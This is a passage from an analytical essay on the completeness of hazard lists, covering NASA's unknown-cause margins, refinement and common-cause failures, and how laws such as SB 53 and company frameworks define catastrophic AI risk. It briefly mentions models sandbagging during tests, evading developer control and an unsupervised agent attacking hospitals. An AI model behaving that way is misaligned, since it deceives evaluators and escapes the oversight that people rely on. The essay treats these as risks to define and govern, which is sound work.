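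Physicians make the same mistake. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995), 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them assigned probabilities to two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, received 31% from doctors who saw the shorter list and 16% from those who saw the longer one.

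The wording can affect decisions too. Redelmeier and colleagues gave medical students two descriptions of the same patient, a woman taking steroids who had a fever and headache. Both mentioned that many diagnoses were possible. When the description named only sinusitis, 20% of students recommended a brain scan. When it also named four conditions more serious than sinusitis, 32% did.

Forgetting only partly explains the result of the car experiment. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three possible reasons why people underestimate "all other" causes. The main reason was availability, which is the tendency to judge a cause by how easily it comes to mind. Ambiguity also contributed, because some causes could belong to more than one branch. A cold morning can weaken a battery or thicken the engine oil, so someone who sees no engine branch may reasonably put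 the failure under the battery. Russo and Kolzow found no sign that people gave too little to "all other" because they trusted the tree's designer to have included everything important.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated experiments on a closely related effect, in which people's estimates shift according to how the wording divides up the possibilities. They call the replication mostly successful, though the effects were weaker than in the original and some items showed no consistent support. The suggested mechanism is that people start by giving each category an equal share. In the car experiment, this would have raised the starting point for "all other problems" from one seventh to one quarter when the researchers removed three branches. Some of the students' small increase for that category may therefore not have come from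 noticing the omission.

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking up broad categories and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. This is good advice for a doctor, who can find the missing diagnoses in a textbook. But analysts of a new system can break up only the part of "everything else" that they can think of, and they will probably underestimate the rest.

### A margin for unknown causes

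NASA has approached the problem from the other end, by starting with the total. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, add a branch for unknown causes to a fault tree, beneath an OR gate. Let $P_K$ be the probability of failure from known causes, $P_U$ from unknown causes and $P_T$ from any cause. If known and unknown causes are independent, then

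$$P_T=P_K+P_U-P_KP_U,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P_U=\frac{P_T-P_K}{1-P_K}.$$

In Everett and Dezfuli's example, the risk assessment gives a probability of 0.1 for the known causes, and people familiar with such systems believe the total is about 0.3. The unknown causes then have a probability of $0.2/0.9$, or about 0.22. Allowing for uncertainty in both inputs, Everett and Dezfuli get 0.23, so more than half of the risk comes from the unknown causes in the "everything else" category.

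The 0.3 comes from experience with similar systems, since the fault tree can't supply it. Everett and Dezfuli give the example of launch vehicles. The failure probability of past designs has never fallen much below 1 in 200 per launch, so a risk assessment that gave 1 in 10,000 for a new rocket would be suspect. An engineer can have excellent reasons to suspect that a novel system will fail in unexpected ways and still have no idea whether the total probability is 0.3 or 0.003. Everett and Dezfuli are therefore wrong, or at least too quick, to argue that the need for such a figure is no real constraint because anyone without a belief about the total would have no reason to suspect unknown causes.

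The subtraction can also mislead designers. If they fix a known fault and reduce $P_K$ from 0.1 to 0.05, but leave the total at 0.3, the formula raises $P_U$ from 0.22 to 0.26. The repair then seems to have moved risk to unknown causes. To prevent this, analysts must revise the total whenever they learn something about the known causes.

Everett and Dezfuli do this with a *completeness factor*, the fraction of the total risk that the assessment has found. They expect it to average 0.3, roughly in line with guidelines in the *NASA System Safety Handbook* (Dezfuli, Benjamin and Everett, 2014) for new systems developed under moderate to significant time pressure, such as the Space Shuttle. The assessment found a risk of 0.1, which moves their estimate of the total only from 0.3 to 0.32, because 0.1 is about a third of 0.3, close to the fraction they expected. Had they expected the assessment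 to find 80% of the risk, the same result would have pointed to a total of about 0.125. The estimate depends heavily on the completeness factor, and a new kind of system has no track record from which to estimate that factor.

The shuttle shows why NASA wants a margin. Early in the programme, its risk assessment found only a small fraction of the risk that later became apparent. Some of the rest was underappreciated more than unknown. Engineers had seen O-ring damage and falling foam on earlier flights, before hot gas leaking past an O-ring seal led to the loss of *Challenger* and insulating foam from the fuel tank punctured *Columbia*'s wing. A margin can cover such underestimates as well as causes that nobody had imagined.

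A number for the category is useful if it can change a decision. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, are wary of comparing a risk estimate taken at face value with a safety threshold. Everett and Dezfuli give an example of the danger in which the system looks acceptable with very high confidence from the risk assessment alone, but is probably unacceptable once they include unknown causes, because the limit lies between the two estimates.

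Engineers can also update the estimate with experience. Everett and Dezfuli's distribution for $P_U$ is equivalent to having seen about 8 such failures in 35 missions. Twenty more missions without one would make that 8 in 55 and reduce the estimate from 0.23 to about 0.15. They also propose an unknown-causes branch at every level of the tree, so that engineers can see which subsystems are most likely to fail from unknown causes and test those first.

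The pruned-tree experiments suggest that experts who have just studied an incomplete fault tree may underestimate the total, so analysts should ask for that estimate before showing them the tree.

### Open-ended entries in AI rules

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act (2024) defines a *systemic risk* as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the products that others build on it.

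"Society as a whole" is the "everything else" category of losses, since almost any large harm outside the other four headings will fit under it. The Act also sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars of damage for a systemic risk, unlike some American state laws. But the definition is less open about how the harm comes about, because an effect that nobody could reasonably have foreseen does not count as a harmful effect until it has happened.

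The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, names four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other possible risks under the Act's five kinds of harm, using what they know about the model and similar models, including incidents and near misses. They then decide which of these risks are systemic.

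This improves on an "everything else" entry because a specific company has to carry out a specific search. But the requirements are still stricter for the four named risks, for which signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based on what the model can do. For any other risk, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The Code also requires a safety margin, for instance to allow for tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities, but companies apply it only to the risks they have identified. No margin covers the risks that the search missed, however poor the search was.

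The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, had an explicit residual category. It tracked four kinds of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It also set up a workstream to look for "unknown unknowns". OpenAI graded each of the four risks from low to critical and committed not to deploy a model that remained above medium after safeguards. Unknown unknowns had no grades, so a risk the workstream found could not trigger the deployment rule until OpenAI made it a category of its own.

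The April 2025 revision no longer lists unknown unknowns beside the named risks. It tracks three categories (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and adds "research categories" for risks that do not meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking, such as sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. A research category is more useful than "unknown unknowns" for a risk that somebody has already named, because researchers can study it. But one criterion for tracking is that the risk be measurable, so the risks OpenAI understands least are the least likely to join the tracked categories, which are the part of the framework that can delay a release.

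### Giving the category something to do

An "everything else" category is useful when it comes with a reserve, a monitor or a stopping rule. A reserve is spare protection that works whatever the cause, such as NASA's margin. A monitor is a person or system that looks for events outside the list and reports them. A stopping rule is a condition set in advance for halting the activity or continuing the analysis.

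If a swimming pool's hazard list includes "anything else that endangers a swimmer", the owner could prepare for that entry by employing one more lifeguard than the listed dangers require, keeping a log of incidents that fit no other entry, and clearing the water whenever someone is in trouble for no visible reason. If a faulty underwater lamp electrified the water, clearing the pool would protect most of the swimmers even if nobody had thought of electrocution, but the extra lifeguard might dive in and become the next victim. A reserve against unknown causes can fail for the same reason as the protection it supplements, so it works best when it is a different kind of protection.

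Analysts also need a stopping rule, because they can always look for more scenarios. *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis*, a set of research slides, proposes one based on the decision to be made. The method estimates a range for the probability of violating a safety limit, and the analysis is comprehensive enough when that range permits a definite verdict. In the example, even the narrower of two ranges runs from 3.3% to 86%, so the analysts have to continue. The rule prevents them from stopping merely because they have run out of ideas, but the range comes from experts' beliefs and computer simulations, and a scenario absent from both may not widen it.

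The EU's Code has a monitor by this test, since it requires companies to keep watching a model after release and to report serious incidents. But it has no rule for incidents that fit none of the risks a company had identified. Companies could count these incidents each year, publish the number, and agree beforehand how many would delay the next model.

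## Does completeness at one level survive a more detailed description?

Analysts usually start with a rough description of a system, often because the design is unfinished, and later add more parts, connections and possible behaviours. Computer scientists call this *refinement*. A hazard list that was complete for the rough description stays complete if the new detail only subdivides possibilities the analysts had already covered. If the detail introduces possibilities that the rough description left out, the list may no longer be complete.

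### Dividing without losing anything

Categories form an *exhaustive partition* when every possibility falls into exactly one of them. Suppose the categories $A_1,\dots,A_n$ cover the set $S$ of all possibilities, and analysts divide each $A_i$ into smaller categories $B_{i1}, B_{i2},\dots$ that cover it. Then the smaller categories cover everything too:

$$S=\bigcup_i A_i=\bigcup_i\bigcup_j B_{ij}.$$

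Any possibility is in some $A_i$, and so in one of the pieces of that $A_i$. The argument works for any number of levels, as long as every division is exhaustive.

A complete hazard list can become incomplete if even one hazard is carelessly divided into narrower ones. Leveson and Thomas divide "Aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" into ten narrower hazards, all about the aircraft's own movement. If a baggage truck drives into a parked aircraft, the two have come too close, but the case fits none of the ten. Leveson and Thomas got their list by asking what the designers would need to control, which is a sensible question for people about to design brakes. But it doesn't produce a partition of the original hazard, so an engineer who worked only from the ten would miss a case that the original included.

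A safer way to divide is to start from success. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, advises analysts to begin by writing a very clear description of the scenario in which everything goes as planned. Kaplan pictures this as a path through the system's possible states, so that every risk scenario must leave the path somewhere. If success requires the steps $A_1$ to $A_n$, then

$$\neg(A_1\wedge\dots\wedge A_n)=\neg A_1\vee\dots\vee\neg A_n,$$

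and analysts can sort every failure by the first step that went wrong.

The same logic applies to Hierarchical Holographic Modeling (HHM), Yacov Haimes's method for describing a large system from several perspectives. According to *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling (HHM) into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (2001), each box in an HHM diagram represents actions or results that success requires. The box can therefore also represent the scenarios in which at least one of them fails to happen, and together the boxes give a complete set of these scenarios. The boxes may overlap, since two requirements can fail in the same accident. The set is still complete, but adding up the boxes' probabilities would count some accidents twice.

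Whether the list includes an accident depends on how the analysts describe success. Thomas recounts that in 2010 workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig reported a successful pressure test when oil was already seeping into the well. They had followed the required procedure, but earlier tests had clogged a pipe, which made a key instrument reading invalid. If success means carrying out the procedure, the workers never left the planned path, so the accident is on the list only if success means that no oil enters the well.

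Different methods also divide the same problem into different sets of scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick's earlier definition made the set of scenarios part of the risk itself, so two teams using different methods would have been describing different risks. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001) found this awkward. In *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, they revised the definition to treat each team's set as an approximation of a "true" set, which belongs to the problem and does not depend on the method.

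The partition argument needs that fixed set. If $S$ stays the same, two teams can divide it quite differently and both have complete lists. If a more detailed description adds possibilities to $S$, the old categories may not cover them, and subdividing those categories more carefully won't help. Kaplan and colleagues say that differing scenario sets are not a problem in practice, which seems a little too relaxed because nobody can consult the true set. Analysts have only the possibilities in their current model, and these can change whenever someone adds detail.

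### Opening the doors on the wrong side

One row of Thomas's table for the automatic train doors covers a train stopped at a platform with no emergency, and it lists opening the doors as not hazardous. But trains usually have doors on both sides, and many platforms are on one side only, so the row also covers opening the doors on the far side, where a passenger could fall onto the track.

After the refinement, the table's eight contexts still cover every situation the train can be in. But the row contains two cases, and its verdict is right for only one of them.

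The list of losses covers the far side, since it includes injury from falling out of the train, but it is less clear whether the hazard does. As worded, the hazard covers doors that open outside a station or while the train is out of line with the platform, and this train is in a station and properly aligned. A sympathetic reader would say that Thomas meant to include the far doors because they are obviously not at a platform, but a program that worked from the wording would leave them out.

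To correct the table, an engineer needs a new variable, the side that the platform is on. The command needs dividing as well, because a controller that can only open all the doors at once has no safe way to let people out. For a stopped, aligned train with no emergency, the single entry "not hazardous" becomes four:

| Command | Platform on the left | Platform on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Open the left doors | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
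| Open the right doors | Hazardous | Not hazardous |

This makes more work. Dividing all four of the controller's commands by side gives eight, and the four variables become five, so the program now generates

$$8\times2\times2^5=512$$

candidates, up from 128. If a train can be longer than its platform, the engineer needs yet another variable for the carriages at the back.

A cautious rule that lists a context as safe only if every more detailed case within it is safe would have avoided the wrong verdict. Under that rule, opening the doors at a platform counts as hazardous until someone divides the command by side. The rule is sound, but it would help only an engineer who already suspected that the row included an unsafe case.

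### Two channels that share a cause

More detail can also reveal connections between parts that looked separate in the rough description. In a *common-cause failure*, a single event disables several components at once, which is especially damaging when those components are meant to back each other up.

Suppose either of two channels can shut down a machine, and each has a probability of 0.001 of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is $0.001^2$, or 0.000001. Now suppose, for illustration, that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. Then

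$$P(\text{both fail})\approx 0.05\times0.001+(0.95\times0.001)^2\approx0.00005,$$

about fifty times the first figure. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause. A third channel exposed to the same cause would reduce the probability by only about 2%, whereas reducing the shared fraction from 5% to 1% would cut it by a factor of nearly five. Adding more copies of the same equipment is therefore a poor use of money until someone has dealt with what the copies have in common.

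A fault tree shows exactly what has changed. Write each channel's failure as a private cause or the shared cause $K$, so that $A=A'+K$ and $B=B'+K$. Then

$$A\cdot B=(A'+K)\cdot(B'+K)=A'\cdot B'+K.$$

The AND gate in the rough tree was correct, because the machine still fails to stop only if both channels fail. But the rough tree had only one minimal cut set, with two members, and the detailed tree adds a minimal cut set with a single member. Designers who took the rough tree as proof that no single event could defeat the system would have been wrong.

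The space shuttle *Challenger* had a primary and a backup O-ring in its booster joints, which engineers originally considered independent. Thomas notes that low temperature and mechanical pressure affected both. When NASA's Marshall center proposed reclassifying the joint as non-redundant, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against the change. NASA eventually reclassified it, but the issue still contributed to the 1986 accident.

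Physical layout is a shared cause of failure that is easy to miss, because a functional diagram doesn't show it. A United Airlines DC-10 that crashed in 1989 had three separate hydraulic systems for moving its control surfaces. A functional diagram would have shown them as three independent boxes, but all three had lines in the tail, close to the middle engine. When that engine's fan disk broke apart over Iowa, the damage drained all three systems. The crew had no procedure for this and steered with the thrust of the two remaining engines as far as Sioux City, where the aircraft crashed on landing, killing more than 100 of the 296 people on board.

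Aircraft engineers look for such connections through *common-cause analysis*, which consists of three methods. In *zonal safety analysis*, they go through the aircraft compartment by compartment and examine how the equipment in each one could affect its neighbours. In *particular risk analysis*, they take one event, such as an engine burst or a fire, and trace everything it could reach. In *common-mode analysis*, they check whether supposedly independent equipment shares a design, a manufacturer or a maintenance procedure. Sun and colleagues observe that many causes found by zonal and particular risk analysis involve components that should not interact in normal conditions, and that researchers in model-based safety assessment have studied such causes relatively little.

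Zonal analysis can be complete relative to a list of compartments and their contents. Particular risk analysis also depends on a list of events, which someone has to think of. Leveson and Thomas warn that a control structure does not typically capture physical proximity, so an STPA team needs something like both analyses.

Some shared causes are functional and would appear in a sufficiently detailed control structure. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a remotely piloted aircraft, a rough diagram has a single arrow for the pilot's commands, but the commands may pass through a console, a network switch, a radio transmitter and a satellite before reaching the aircraft. If the rough diagram had one arrow for steering and another for an emergency stop, a more detailed diagram might show that both use the same radio.

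Leveson and Thomas also describe a battery malfunction that created a hazard and disabled the safeguard against it. The manufacturer of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A system of fans and valves should have removed the smoke, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered that system. The valves could not move, so the system could not effectively direct the smoke out of the aircraft.

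New links can change how a part behaves without breaking anything else. At the University of Graz, the rudder pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator's software left out the small nose-down movement that pilots feel as an aircraft stops. Without that feedback, pilots braked longer and harder. An engineer who tested the pedals alone would have found nothing wrong, because the problem lay in a loop between the software, the pilot and the pedals.

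### Behaviour that the model ruled out

Sometimes the detailed system can do something that the rough description rules out. In another of Leveson and Thomas's examples, navy pilots were ferrying missiles, and one of them tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front as a planned test. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target. The aircraft's software was designed to substitute a different missile when the chosen one was badly placed, so it fired a live one. Apparently nobody involved knew about this feature.

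In a reasonable rough model of the aircraft, the pilot chooses a missile and the aircraft fires that missile, so the test is safe. The substitution rule adds a sequence of events in which the pilot orders a dummy and the aircraft fires a live missile. No subdivision of the original possibilities would have produced this sequence.

The Washington state ferries had a less dangerous surprise of this kind. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved while the engine was off. The ferries' motion triggered the device, so the rental cars would not start when they reached port, and the whole ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The device worked as intended, but its designers apparently had not considered that a parked car might be on a ferry.

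### What the rough model has to allow

In each of the three kinds of failure above, the detailed system has at least one sequence of events that the rough model lacks. The doors open at a platform and someone falls onto the track, one event disables both channels, or the pilot orders a dummy and a live missile leaves the aircraft. This suggests a general condition under which a hazard list that is complete for the rough model is also complete for the detailed system.

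Let $M$ be the rough model and $D$ the detailed one. Let $\alpha$ translate each state of $D$ into a state of $M$ by leaving out the extra detail. The condition is that $M$ allows at least everything that $D$ can do:

$$\text{for every run } (d_0,\dots,d_n)\text{ of }D:\quad (\alpha(d_0),\dots,\alpha(d_n))\text{ is a run of }M.$$

When several detailed steps translate into the same rough step, the repeats can be deleted. The two models must also agree on what counts as a loss.

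If the hazard list $H$ is complete for $M$, it is also complete for $D$. Any run of $D$ that ends in a loss translates to a run of $M$ that ends in a loss, so it passes through a hazard in $H$ first. The detailed state at that point is an instance of the same hazard. The proof holds whatever the extra details are, as long as $M$ allows the translation of every run of $D$.

A model that meets this condition is an *over-approximation*. It allows everything that can happen, and may also allow things that never do. The model of the Elbe tunnel, for instance, revealed a design flaw because it allowed two overhigh vehicles to travel at very different speeds. With a simpler model in which all vehicles travelled at the same speed, the proof of safety would have succeeded despite the flaw.

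STPA over-approximates in some places and not in others. Leveson and Thomas stress that an arrow in a control structure shows only that a command can be sent, not that the controller will send the right command or that anyone will obey it. They also tell analysts to list an unsafe control action even if a safeguard should prevent harm, because the safeguard may not work. A more detailed description can therefore add a lot about the existing arrows without contradicting the analysis. But if the analysts have not drawn a connection between two parts, they have in effect assumed that the parts cannot affect each other, even though heat, smoke or flying metal could travel from one to the other.

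Over-approximation causes false alarms. A railway model in which trains can jump from one track to another will contain collisions that can't happen on the real railway, and engineers will have to add enough detail to rule them out. At the extreme, a model in which anything can happen satisfies the condition for every system. Analysts can treat an AI model this way too, but then they can't prove that any accident is impossible.

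Probabilities also do not carry over from a rough model to a detailed one. A rough model may meet the condition by allowing both channels to fail together, without including how often this happens. Its hazard list would still be complete for the detailed system, but a probability calculated by assuming that the channels fail independently would still be fifty times too low.

Checking the condition is feasible when both models are formal, because a program or a proof can compare their runs. The missile software must have contained the substitution rule, so comparing the code with the pilots' idea of the aircraft could have exposed it. But the detailed model is still a model, and if both models leave out the antenna, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

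### Why secrecy may not carry down

The condition works for properties that analysts can check one run at a time, such as "the doors never open while the train is moving". If every run of $M$ has the property, and every run of $D$ translates into a run of $M$, then every run of $D$ has it too.

Properties about what *could* happen, however, may not carry down to a more detailed model. One of Thomas's hazards is that passengers are unable to get out in an emergency. Suppose the rough model allows the doors either to open or to stay shut, and the detailed design keeps them shut in every emergency. The rough model allows every run of the detailed design, yet passengers can no longer get out. An engineer can avoid this by replacing the ability with a deadline, such as requiring the doors to open within ten seconds of the train stopping in an emergency. Each run either meets the deadline or doesn't,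 so the requirement carries down.

Secrecy is harder to repair. Suppose a clinic texts its patients a reminder the day after a blood test, and the specification allows the clinic to send it in the morning or the afternoon, whatever the result. Someone who notices when the text arrives learns nothing, because all four combinations are possible:

| Result | Text arrives | Allowed by the specification | Happens in the finished software |
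|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Morning | Yes | Yes |
| Positive | Afternoon | Yes | No |
| Negative | Morning | Yes | No |
| Negative | Afternoon | Yes | Yes |

The programmer reasonably decides to handle urgent cases first. The software does nothing that the specification forbids, but anyone who sees a patient's phone light up in the morning now knows the result. Computer scientists use the term *refinement paradox* for the fact that an implementation can be insecure even though it does only what a secure specification allows.

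The paradox arises because secrecy requires alternatives. For every run, there has to be another with the same arrival time and a different result. Refinement usually removes options, and it may remove the alternative run that kept the observer from inferring the result. A safety property such as "the doors never open while the train is moving" can't be broken this way, because removing runs never creates a bad one.

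Not every security property has this weakness. "No patient record leaves the clinic's network" is a claim about each run separately, so it still holds in the more detailed description, as an ordinary safety property would. But even where all the alternatives survive, their frequencies can reveal a secret. Suppose half the patients are positive, and the software sends 90% of positive patients' texts in the morning but only 10% of other patients' texts. All four combinations of result and sending time still occur, but a patient who gets a morning text has a 90% chance of being positive.

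The clinic could require from the start that the software choose the time without using the test result, and then check that every later version does so. A team whose losses include a leak of sensitive data has more rechecking to do than a team concerned only with collisions, because it has to recheck even when a design change only narrows what the system may do.

### Repeating the analysis at each level

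Few rough models can accommodate everything, so engineers repeat the hazard analysis as they add detail. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting rough even when the details are already known, because this is quicker and shows the broader problems first. Their control structure for an aircraft's brakes begins with the crew, the aircraft and a few subsystems. They then add an automatic brake unit, and later divide it into one controller for automatic braking and another for the hydraulics.

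Each of these steps can add a hazardous interaction that the previous diagram could not represent. For instance, a rough control structure may show a flight crew of two or three pilots as one box. Leveson and Thomas point out that when several people can each act on the same process, responsibility can become diffuse, and each may make assumptions about what the others are doing. Two pilots may each think the other is braking, but a table of commands for "the crew" has no row for that case.

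Kaplan describes a technique that suits this kind of search, taken from TRIZ, a Russian theory of inventive problem-solving. Analysts ask how they would *make* something go wrong if they wanted to, instead of asking what can go wrong. A would-be saboteur of the train doors would think of the far side fairly quickly. The technique doesn't guarantee completeness, but it encourages people to look for what the system can do and not just for ways it departs from the plan.

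In Leveson and Thomas's upward check, if the detailed analysis finds an unsafe control action that fits none of the listed hazards, the analyst has to add a hazard or reword one. In the train example, the controller opens the left doors when the platform is on the right. The loss is already on the list, but the hazard as worded does not include this case. A better wording would be "Doors open while the train is moving or where there is no platform outside them". That covers doors opening on the wrong side, a train between stations, and a last carriage that extends beyond the end of the platform. It is about as short as the original and would be easier to apply to a new kind of train.

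A finding that does have a parent hazard can still overturn an earlier verdict. Because of the wrong-side doors, engineers would have to correct the "not hazardous" row and any safety requirement that relied on it, even if the hazard had been worded perfectly. To find everything affected, they need to know the assumptions behind each verdict. Thomas records one such assumption in a note under the train table. Opening the doors of a moving train counts as hazardous even in an emergency, because passengers are assumed to be able to escape into the next car. If a later design has no doors between the cars, engineers can see from the note which row to reconsider.

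## Can catastrophic losses from AI be defined precisely enough to start from?

A hazard list is complete only relative to a set of losses, so people have to be able to tell whether one of those losses has happened. Aircraft engineers rarely argue about whether a crash counts as a loss. There is less agreement about which outcomes from AI count as catastrophic, and lawmakers and AI companies have published definitions that differ widely in how much harm they require and how they add it up.

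A usable definition has to specify which kinds of harm count and to whom, how much harm is enough, over what period to add it up, and how much the AI must have contributed. In an STPA analysis of an aircraft, an ordinary loss such as "loss of life or injury to people" can leave most of this unspecified, because any death counts and everyone knows which aircraft was involved. But a general-purpose AI model with many millions of users will have some connection to a great many deaths, and a definition with no threshold and no test of contribution could include nearly all of them.

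### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It applies to developers of *frontier models*, general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The Act, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.

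That harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

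New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same definition almost word for word (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with a law that Dougherty describes as mirroring the other two (*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

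In the language of hazard analysis, this definition combines a loss with a list of ways to reach it. Suppose a grid operator lets a model balance a city's electricity supply, and a mistake by the model causes a blackout that kills 200 people. The model has not helped with a weapon, committed anything like a crime or evaded control, so the accident falls outside the definition even though the death toll is four times the threshold. The Act gives up much of the benefit of starting from the loss because it fixes the routes to that loss in advance. Lawmakers may have wanted to leave such accidents to other laws, but anyone who borrows the definition for a hazard analysis should remove the list first.

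The structure of the Act's definition is also easy to misread. The evasion matters only if it could lead to the deaths or the damage, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents the deaths or damage, the weapons help, the unsupervised crime and the evasion as four separate alternatives. On that reading, a model that briefly evaded its developer's control and hurt nobody would already be a catastrophe.

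### What the developers count

OpenAI has two definitions. One is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it complies with the new laws. The framework uses roughly the Californian thresholds, but it refers to more than 50 "fatalities", where the Act also counts serious injuries. An attack that seriously injured 80 people and killed none would therefore meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's paraphrase of it. However, the framework introduces the figure with "including", so it may cover such an attack anyway.

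OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*, which the company still treats as the foundation of its approach, sets a much higher threshold. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds" at least 200, that is about 40 times as many people and 200 times as much money as in the Californian law. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

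Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) described a similar scale, giving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. It counted only devastation that a model directly caused and that would not have occurred without the model. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy several times, and in December 2025 it published a separate compliance framework for SB 53. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) relies on *critical capability levels*, which describe what a model can do. One level covers models that give weapon-makers enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

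SB 53 requires every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks as the Act defines them. The definition therefore binds all three companies in California, whatever scale they use for their own decisions.

### The same cases under each definition

The definitions' thresholds differ so much that a case of fixed size would mostly show which threshold is higher. The table therefore scales each case to the threshold of the definition it is applied to.

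| Definition | Enough deaths, but spread over many incidents | Damage 1% below the money threshold, nobody hurt | Enough deaths at once, with the AI as one contributor of several |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | Not covered, if each event is a separate incident | Not covered as harm, though the risk beforehand may have been | Covered if the contribution was material |
| OpenAI, governance framework | As above, except that "including" leaves room for more | As above | As above |
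| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Covered | No exact threshold to fall below | Covered as severe harm; a separate criterion concerns what AI adds |
| Anthropic, 2023 policy | Apparently covered | No exact threshold to fall below | Covered only if the AI was a direct and necessary cause |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | Covered in principle, since expected harm adds up | A matter of judgement | Covered if the AI adds enough expected harm |

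Suppose an unsupervised agent breaks into the networks of 120 hospitals over a year and one patient dies at each. Let $d_i$ be the number of people killed or seriously injured in incident $i$. The laws in California and New York require

$$\max_i d_i > 50 \quad\text{and not merely}\quad \sum_i d_i > 50.$$

Here the maximum is 1 and the sum is 120. Neither law defines "incident", so a prosecutor could argue that the whole campaign was a single one. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an earlier draft of SB 53 covered harm to more than 100 people from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". That draft would have covered the hospital campaign as a scheme or course of conduct. The legislature later lowered the number to 50 but dropped those two terms, so the enacted law covers the campaign only if it counts as a single incident.

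Mass-produced products often cause harm that is spread over many incidents. A compensation fund attributed 124 deaths in many separate crashes to General Motors's faulty ignition switches, and a rule that required more than 50 deaths in one incident would not have counted any of them. Adding up every death won't work either, because any widely used product will eventually pass 50. A sensible rule would add up deaths that share a cause, such as one fault in one model, over a stated period.

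The money threshold is arbitrary, but this matters less to an analyst assessing risk in advance than to an official classifying an incident afterwards. The official has to place an attack that did $990 million of damage below a billion-dollar threshold. But a developer whose forecast for such an attack was centred on $990 million would have had to admit nearly even odds of exceeding the threshold, which is surely a material risk.

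Treating deaths and money separately creates a stranger gap. An attack that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither threshold, while one that kills 51 and destroys nothing meets the first. A combined rule could close the gap by counting any incident with

$$\frac{d}{50}+\frac{m}{\$1\text{ billion}}>1,$$

where $m$ is the damage. The attack above scores 1.7. The cost is that the rule openly prices a death at $20 million, which lawmakers might not want to defend.

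Contribution is the hardest of the five matters. Suppose a group with some training in biology releases a pathogen and 200 people die. A supplier sold them materials without checking who they were, a former colleague gave advice, and an AI model solved several problems that had held them up for months. Under Anthropic's 2023 wording, the case counts only if the attack would have failed without the model. That test fails when the group has more help than it needs. If they consulted two models and either would have been enough, neither was necessary, so the case would not count for either model.

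California's "materially contribute" standard avoids this problem but sets no threshold for what is material. The Act also excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. If each of the model's answers was in some textbook, a developer could argue that the exclusion applies, even though the group's difficulty had been knowing which textbook. An early version of New York's bill was narrower still, since harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. One of the criteria for tracking a risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is that the outcome be "net new", meaning that nobody could have achieved it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.

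Engineers can often begin a hazard analysis without first applying the contribution test. To prevent a pathogen release, they need to know whether they can control the model's part in it, not how to divide blame between the supplier and the model.

### Is loss of control a loss?

"Loss of control" is variously defined as an outcome, a state or a matter of degree. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes an outcome in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. OpenAI's governance framework describes a state, the "inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and the EU's Code of Practice uses similar wording. SB 53 requires developers to report a "loss of control" that causes death or bodily injury, but doesn't define the phrase.

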